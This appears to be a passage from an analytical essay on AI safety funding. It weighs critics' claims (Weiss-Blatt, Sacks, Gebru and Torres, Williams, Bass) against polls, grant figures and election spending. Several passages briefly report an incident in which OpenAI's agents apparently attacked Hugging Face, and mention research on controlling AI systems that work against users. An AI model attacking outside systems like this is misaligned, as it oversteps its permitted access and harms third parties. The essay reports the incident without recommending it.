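Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research, a firm that works for Democrats, in which the importance people gave to AI rose more in one week than in the previous year. The speed of the rise suggests that the week's events caused it. Coxon's posts came first, but Hubinger's reply, the chief executives' statements and days of television coverage followed so quickly that nobody can say how much each contributed.

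CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it. In Quinnipiac's poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. When asked to choose, 52% were more worried about people using AI to do harm and 33% about AI agents acting on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI in the AP-NORC poll. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, a group that includes those whose warnings had started the argument.

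*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56% of midterm voters in NBC's November exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result does not distinguish voters angry about electricity bills from voters afraid of extinction.

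## The argument from funding and the answers to it

Tyler Johnston and the people he investigated disagree about AI, but both think a good way to judge a message is to trace the money behind it. Critics of AI safety have reasoned like this since 2023 and have drawn different conclusions from the same grants. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, and David Sacks believe donors manufactured the public's fear of AI. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres see the money as an expression of ideology. Other critics, including some who want to stop AI development, think the donors are too close to AI companies to oppose them.

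These charges are hard to reconcile, because someone who pays to frighten the public about AI seems an unlikely ally of the firms that sell it, unless the fear helps those firms.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

Weiss-Blatt collects the grants listed by funders and public databases, sorts them by recipient and adds them up. In her first map, in 2023, she put effective altruists' spending on the field at half a billion dollars since 2014. That figure appears in Techdirt's *2023* alongside a description of "a well-oiled 'x-risk' machine". Two years later she had mapped hundreds of groups and counted more than $1 billion, much of it from Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She concluded that the movement was top-down rather than grassroots.

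In November 2025, Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' distrust of AI and said that "propaganda money" had reshaped the debate, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). As evidence, he cited polling in which 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States.

That comparison is weak. Stanford University's AI Index, which published the same percentages, gave 40% for Canada and 36% for the Netherlands. Unless the propaganda worked equally well in those countries, something else explains most of the gap with China. The question was also about benefits and harms in general, so a worker who feared losing a job would have counted towards Sacks's case without ever having heard of existential risk.

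Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, made a related point to Roytburg. He said that most people worry about AI because of cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If donors had created the public's fear, the public would probably fear the same things they do. Adelstein is only partly right, because large majorities also tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity. But the experiments with messages found that messages about jobs move people more than messages about extinction, which would be unexpected if a billion dollars of propaganda about extinction had shaped public opinion.

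A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) answered that AI has "enormous potential" as well as unprecedented risks, and that leaders across the political spectrum share this view. This answer explains the funder's opinion but not how much its grants have done to spread it.

### Rebuilding the $2.879 billion

In October 2026 Weiss-Blatt revised her funding total up to $2.879 billion. This includes $2.034 billion from Coefficient Giving, $486.2 million from the Future of Life Institute's network, and $216 million, $112.4 million and $30 million from others. The Coefficient figure appears to include money that Coefficient had not yet committed.

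The funder Coefficient Giving gives its own figures in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was "on track" for more than $1 billion in 2026. Subtracting the three-year total of about $1.519 billion from Weiss-Blatt's $2.034 billion leaves $515 million for all earlier years, close to the half-billion she had found for the whole movement by 2023. Her figure therefore makes most sense if it includes the full billion expected for 2026.

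Transfers between organisations can also inflate a total. Suppose Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $10 million, an invented figure, and BlueDot passed on $4 million of it in small grants. Adding up what each organisation gave would produce $14 million, although Coefficient gave only $10 million. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, warns that its table may double-count some money in this way.

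People outside these organisations cannot remove every transfer from Weiss-Blatt's total, but they can set a limit by treating all the money from the three smallest parts as transfers.

| Step | Running total |
|---|---|
| Weiss-Blatt's total | $2.879 billion |
| Take out the $1 billion that Coefficient expected to commit in 2026 | $1.879 billion |
| Put back the $352 million that it committed in August 2026 | $2.231 billion |
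| Take out the three smallest parts, as if every dollar were a transfer | $1.872 billion |

A cautious estimate is therefore about $2 billion. The figure may well be higher, because Coefficient also made grants in other months of 2026 and the smaller funders surely have some money. The correction lowers the total by roughly a quarter to a third, and it will soon be out of date if Coefficient commits the rest as planned.

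It also doesn't refute Weiss-Blatt's main observation. By the bulletin's estimates, Coefficient provided nearly three-quarters of AI safety grants in 2025. Its share should fall to a little over half in 2026, as Longview Philanthropy increases its grants from $60 million to perhaps $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, starts with perhaps $250 million. The field is top-down at least in the sense that one couple's foundation supplies most of the money.

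The Future of Life Institute's $486.2 million share of the total is close to the roughly $500 million in cash it reportedly obtained from Buterin's 2021 gift. If the figure records money received, much of it may not have paid for any persuasion yet. The institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials* lists $7.3 million in grants to charities that year, $3.6 million in payroll and $1.9 million for marketing and communication, though other organisations in the network have their own budgets.

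### What the money bought

Even an accurate total would be a poor measure of spending on propaganda, because most of the large grants pay for research. Coefficient Giving describes grants of $160 million to Resolution, a new organisation researching AI alignment, and more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might be working against their users. Epoch AI, which collects data on the industry, receives $68 million over three years, and an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on safety receives $10 million. These four grants total about $308 million, and none is for a public campaign.

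Research can still influence what people hear. A laboratory with a large budget publishes more papers, and its staff are available when a journalist needs an expert. But this influence is slower and less certain than buying advertisements. A useful map of the funding would separate money for reaching an audience, such as the Tarbell fellowships or the Future of Life Institute's grants to video makers, from money for experiments.

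The argument from funding would also need to account for when the money was committed. Coefficient's commitments of August 2026 cannot have caused the distrust that Sacks complained about nine months earlier. Only earlier funding could help explain the polls of spring 2023, and that came to about half a billion dollars over nine years, much of it for technical work.

A report by the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, gives a much larger figure. According to a New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, the report puts spending by a network centred on Coefficient at $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion in public pledges. Coefficient has given away about $7 billion since 2014 across all its causes, so the $5.9 billion is hard to explain unless it includes a good deal of money unrelated to AI.

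### TESCREAL

Gebru and Torres focus more on the worldview behind the grants than on their size. In 2024 they published an essay on what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds, and some also hope to spread through space. Rationalism here means the community around LessWrong. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven movements share people, donors and ideas, and they trace some of those ideas to twentieth-century eugenicists, who also wanted to engineer a better kind of human.

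On this account, people who promise that AGI will build a paradise and people who warn that it will kill everyone belong to the same tradition. Both treat the arrival of AGI as the most important event in history, and both attract money to laboratories that try to build it. Gebru and Torres would prefer engineers to build systems with a narrow, stated purpose, because nobody can properly test a machine meant to do everything.

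Unlike the propaganda theory, this theory explains why donors who fear AI have put much of their money towards making it safe to build, when fear alone might have led them to pay people to prevent it. Bostrom's definition of existential risk gives them a reason, because it counts permanent technological stagnation as a catastrophe. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) also treats spending as a sign of what people believe, citing $336 million from Open Philanthropy for safety research and OpenAI's grants for work on superhuman systems.

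But the bundle is a poor guide to what any one person thinks. A parent who fears extinction because of a news report about rogue agents may never have heard of cosmism, and Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes does not depend on any view about space or the far future. Tracing an idea to eugenics also does not refute it. Some early statisticians were committed eugenicists, and their methods still work. The history is relevant where the old values survive in the new idea, for instance if someone ranks possible people by intelligence, and a critic has to show this case by case.

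### Shares in Anthropic

The third charge increasingly comes from people who fear superintelligence themselves. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists have become too entangled with AI companies to resist them, and too willing to let machines inherit the future. Williams wants humanists to lead instead. His article appeared in AI Frontiers, a magazine launched by the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had once largely funded.

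Of the financial ties, critics most often mention the early investment in Anthropic by Moskovitz and Tallinn, the field's two most important individual donors. Kevin Bass, a critic of AI safety, made the most sweeping version of the accusation in a post on X six days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Bass (2026) claimed that Moskovitz's foundation, Good Ventures, held $500 million of Anthropic stock in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. He described a loop in which Anthropic's success enriches the foundation, the foundation funds both warnings about AI and the evaluators who would police it, and the warnings make Anthropic's models look more powerful.

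Bass's valuations are unconfirmed, and he overstates the connection when he says that METR, which evaluates AI models, is "on Anthropic's payroll". By his own account, the money comes from a shareholder's foundation, not the company. But people inside the field also suspect that the donors have a large financial stake in AI. Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, a platform for AI safety grants, thinks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Tallinn and Moskovitz are probably "pretty leveraged into AI", and has no obvious reason to exaggerate.

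This dependence may grow. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity and that the company has pledged 5% of its shares. One forecast puts the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Paying out a tenth of that each year would provide $37 billion annually. The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* concludes that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for scrutinising AI companies would shrink too.

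Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, has answered, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Most of the money Coefficient has spent so far comes from Facebook wealth. He also argues that someone has to pay for scrutiny before governments are ready to do it, and that people should not want AI companies to regulate themselves. His best example is Redwood Research, which received a $36.6 million grant from Coefficient and whose chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. But that investigation concerned a competitor of Anthropic, so Anthropic's shareholders had no reason to fear it.

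An owner of Anthropic shares gains from rules that Anthropic can accept and loses from a halt, so a donor biased by this conflict of interest would fund research and moderate regulation and give little or nothing to campaigns for a ban. Moskovitz's $10 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt, therefore counts against what Bass and Williams argue. Tallinn's fund also supports the institute. But Resolution alone received sixteen times as much from Coefficient as the institute did from Moskovitz, as Williams would predict.

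The proportion also has an innocent explanation, since a donor who considers a worldwide halt politically hopeless would put most of the money elsewhere. Luke Muehlhauser, who has long made AI grants at Coefficient, holds a similar view. Posting as lukeprog, he credits most concrete progress on the worst risks to dozens of people working behind the scenes for years, and little of it to "splashy public communications". That a grantmaker at the largest donor rates publicity so low makes the propaganda theory less likely, though it will not reassure people who worry about influence they cannot see.

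### Worry without the money

Many people feared AI even though donors could not have influenced them, which counts against the claim that donors created the fear. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines might eventually take control. Shane Legg and Sam Altman were both worried before Open Philanthropy had made more than a handful of AI grants. Geoffrey Hinton had spent a decade at Google when he began to warn about extinction in 2023, and Google, which had invested heavily in AI, was not paying him to give that warning.

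Some famous scientists are weaker examples. Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley started in 2016 with a large grant from Open Philanthropy, and Yoshua Bengio's institute in Montreal received one the following year. Russell had been warning about AI before his centre existed, so the grant did not give him that opinion, though it helped him gain colleagues and students. Bengio became alarmed only in 2023, six years after the grant, which suggests that the grant did not buy his opinion.

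Public worry is also older than most of the campaigns. In 2015, the year Open Philanthropy began to build up the field, Monmouth University found that 44% of Americans were worried that AI could one day threaten the human race. By January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's release and before either open letter, the figure was 55%. The safety groups' big push to reach the public through videos, a book and a film came later still. Donors might have contributed to the 11-point rise through the experts they funded, but so might ChatGPT. The worry already present in 2015 had another source, and science fiction is an obvious candidate.

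### Money for malaria

Effective altruists often reply that they spend more on global health than on AI. Reid (2026) announced in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that Coefficient and Good Ventures would give $4.5 billion to GiveWell's recommended programmes between 2026 and 2028, including $2 billion for malaria. A recent grant of $62.6 million pays for more than 16 million bednets in Nigeria.

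The claim is right over the longer period. Even Weiss-Blatt's figure for Coefficient's AI spending, $2.034 billion including a projection for 2026, is less than a third of the roughly $7 billion that Coefficient has given away in total. In 2026 alone, AI and global health each get around $1 billion. The global health sum is more than twice the $418 million in grants that GiveWell directed from all its donors the year before (GiveWell, *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026).

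The sixteen million bednets are a good answer to anyone who thinks that effective altruism is a front for AI companies or cares only about people who do not exist yet. They do little to answer the charge that its funding has distorted the debate about AI, because they do not offset the influence of a Senate fellow. Similarly, an oil company's gifts to hospitals would not settle whether it had distorted a debate about climate.

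The two causes are now financially connected. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announces that a share of the earnings from those investments will go to buying nets. This gives the charity a small interest in the success of AI companies, but nobody would conclude from this that malaria is less deadly than the charity says.

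### Election money on both sides

Supporters of AI safety also point out that their opponents are rich. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It wants light regulation and one national rulebook that would override state laws, and it started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

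Its chief rival is Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has also given millions to an associated nonprofit on condition that the money not be spent on elections. Such a condition has limited effect, because a gift that covers a group's other costs frees more of its unrestricted money for campaigning.

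| | For lighter rules | For stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Spent by mid-October 2026 | $28.4 million (Leading the Future and its affiliates) | $48 million (safety groups and individual donors) |
| Spent on Alex Bores, a New York candidate | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |
| Result | Bores lost to Micah Lasher | Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety |

The $48 million figure comes from an analysis shared with Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*. It covers a wider set of donors than the $28.4 million that Hashim and Irwin report for Leading the Future, so the two figures are not strictly comparable. They still undermine the idea that a poor safety movement faces a rich industry. Leading the Future had larger reserves at first, but the safety side spent more freely. OpenAI's Greg Brockman withdrew a second donation of $25 million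 from Leading the Future after employees at the company objected.

Comparisons of spending by the AI industry and the safety movement depend heavily on how an analyst classifies Anthropic. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms. The center, which campaigns for stricter rules on political money, groups OpenAI and Anthropic together as companies trying to elect politicians who support their preferred policies. A report on the safety movement would count some of Anthropic's money as spending against the industry.

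Sacks, who popularised the argument from funding, has interests of his own. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) describes him as a venture capitalist with extensive AI investments who has steered policy to the industry's benefit. The group is a declared opponent, but company filings support part of its case. Hashim's *Innovation Council’s directors include execs at David Sacks’ VC firm* (2026) reports that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against regulation, are senior executives at Craft Ventures, the firm Sacks founded. Hashim edits Transformer, which gets most of its money from Coefficient, so both sides of this exchange have funders with views on the subject.

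The election was also a rough test of whether money can sway public opinion, and spending did little for either side. Bores lost although his supporters outspent his opponents. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending went to contested general-election races, apparently because the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

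If $28 million in advertisements could not make voters relaxed about AI, the total amount donors gave is not enough evidence that a few of them made voters anxious. But advertisements in the last weeks of a campaign serve a different purpose from a decade of grants. Grants for field-building are meant to ensure that senators can find someone to advise them on AI, rather than to change voters' minds before an election.

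### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used its legal dispute with Elon Musk to subpoena several nonprofits, demanding documents that would show who funded them and whether Musk was behind their criticism of the company. They included Encode, which had supported Musk's side in court, and Johnston's Midas Project. The NBC story that led OpenAI to complain about Tarbell's donors was about these subpoenas.

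The company's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said Encode's intervention had raised reasonable questions about its backers. Both groups denied that Musk funded them. Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said the demand also covered private messages about SB 53, a California safety law that Encode had helped promote and that had little to do with Musk's lawsuit.

A company that faces a well-funded opponent in court may fairly ask whether other groups are acting for that opponent, but subpoenas were a bad way to ask. A subpoena costs a large company almost nothing and can occupy a group with a few employees for weeks, so it can discourage criticism whatever the answer is. If groups routinely published their donors' names, companies would have a weaker excuse for using subpoenas, and readers would also know who funds the groups.

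### What a funder's identity can prove

Paying for a claim does not make it less likely to be true, but a paid warning may be weaker evidence. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI poses a grave danger, and then hears experts warn about it. If experts would give that warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it was not, the warning is three times as likely if the danger is real. The listener's estimate should then rise to about 14%.

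Now suppose donors reward warnings so generously that experts would give them nine times in ten whether or not AI is dangerous. The warning then carries no information, so the estimate should stay at 5% rather than fall to zero. A funding map can at most cancel the effect of the testimony. Sacks goes further when he treats the donors' involvement as a reason to think that AI is safe.

The same reasoning applies to reassurance. If investors in AI would pay for optimistic experts whatever the facts, then the experts' optimism should not move the listener either. Someone who discounts both sides completely can still consider incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to wish had never happened. They can also judge any argument they can check step by step, regardless of who paid for it.

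Money has a stronger effect on which claims people hear. One researcher may expect AI to escape human control, while another, equally able, expects it to entrench discrimination. If the first can get a three-year grant in twelve days and the second has to teach four courses, the first will publish more, answer more calls from journalists and train more students. Even though neither has said anything false or changed an opinion for money, a member of the public who counts experts will get the wrong impression of how expert opinion is divided.

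### How to look for the effect

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers a way to measure how much funding affects what people hear about AI risk. Bankman-Fried's Future Fund had promised money to many AI safety projects, then shut down for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers could compare the groups that lost grants with similar groups whose donors were unaffected, counting each group's papers, press quotations and meetings with officials over the next two years. Funding has a large effect if the groups that lost money fell silent and no one took their place, and a smaller one if other people soon made the same arguments. ChatGPT's release in the same month would have affected both sets of groups, so it need not invalidate the comparison.

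Winners could be compared with near misses among organisations as well as fellowship applicants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's ratings show which applicants fell just short of a grant. If those just above the cut-off later got far more media coverage than those just below it, the quality of their ideas would hardly explain the difference.

A survey could show whether the public hears a representative sample of expert opinion. Suppose, hypothetically, that 30% of AI researchers surveyed anonymously considered extinction a negligible risk, but only 5% of the researchers quoted in newspapers on the subject did. A gap that large would be a distortion, but journalists' preference for alarming stories could produce it without any influence from donors. Attributing the gap to donors would require evidence that it was widest among researchers in donor-funded posts, or that it grew as the grants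 did.

Testing the charge about Anthropic would require different records. Coefficient could publish the applications it rejected from groups that want to halt AI development, its reasons for rejecting them, and the size of any stakes its donors still hold in AI companies. Outsiders could compare how often its grantees criticise Anthropic and OpenAI for similar conduct, and do the same for groups with no such donors. If only Coefficient's grantees criticised Anthropic less, that would be evidence for Williams's charge.

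Anthropic's share price may provide a natural test of the argument from funding. Chen asked colleagues how likely the leading AI companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years, and one passed on an AI model's estimate of 10%. After such a crash, donors would have less to give and companies would be less able to advertise. If warnings about extinction then faded much faster than the evidence of danger, the critics would have been largely right that funding sustained the warnings. But a crash might also mean that AI had stopped improving, which would be a good reason to worry less.
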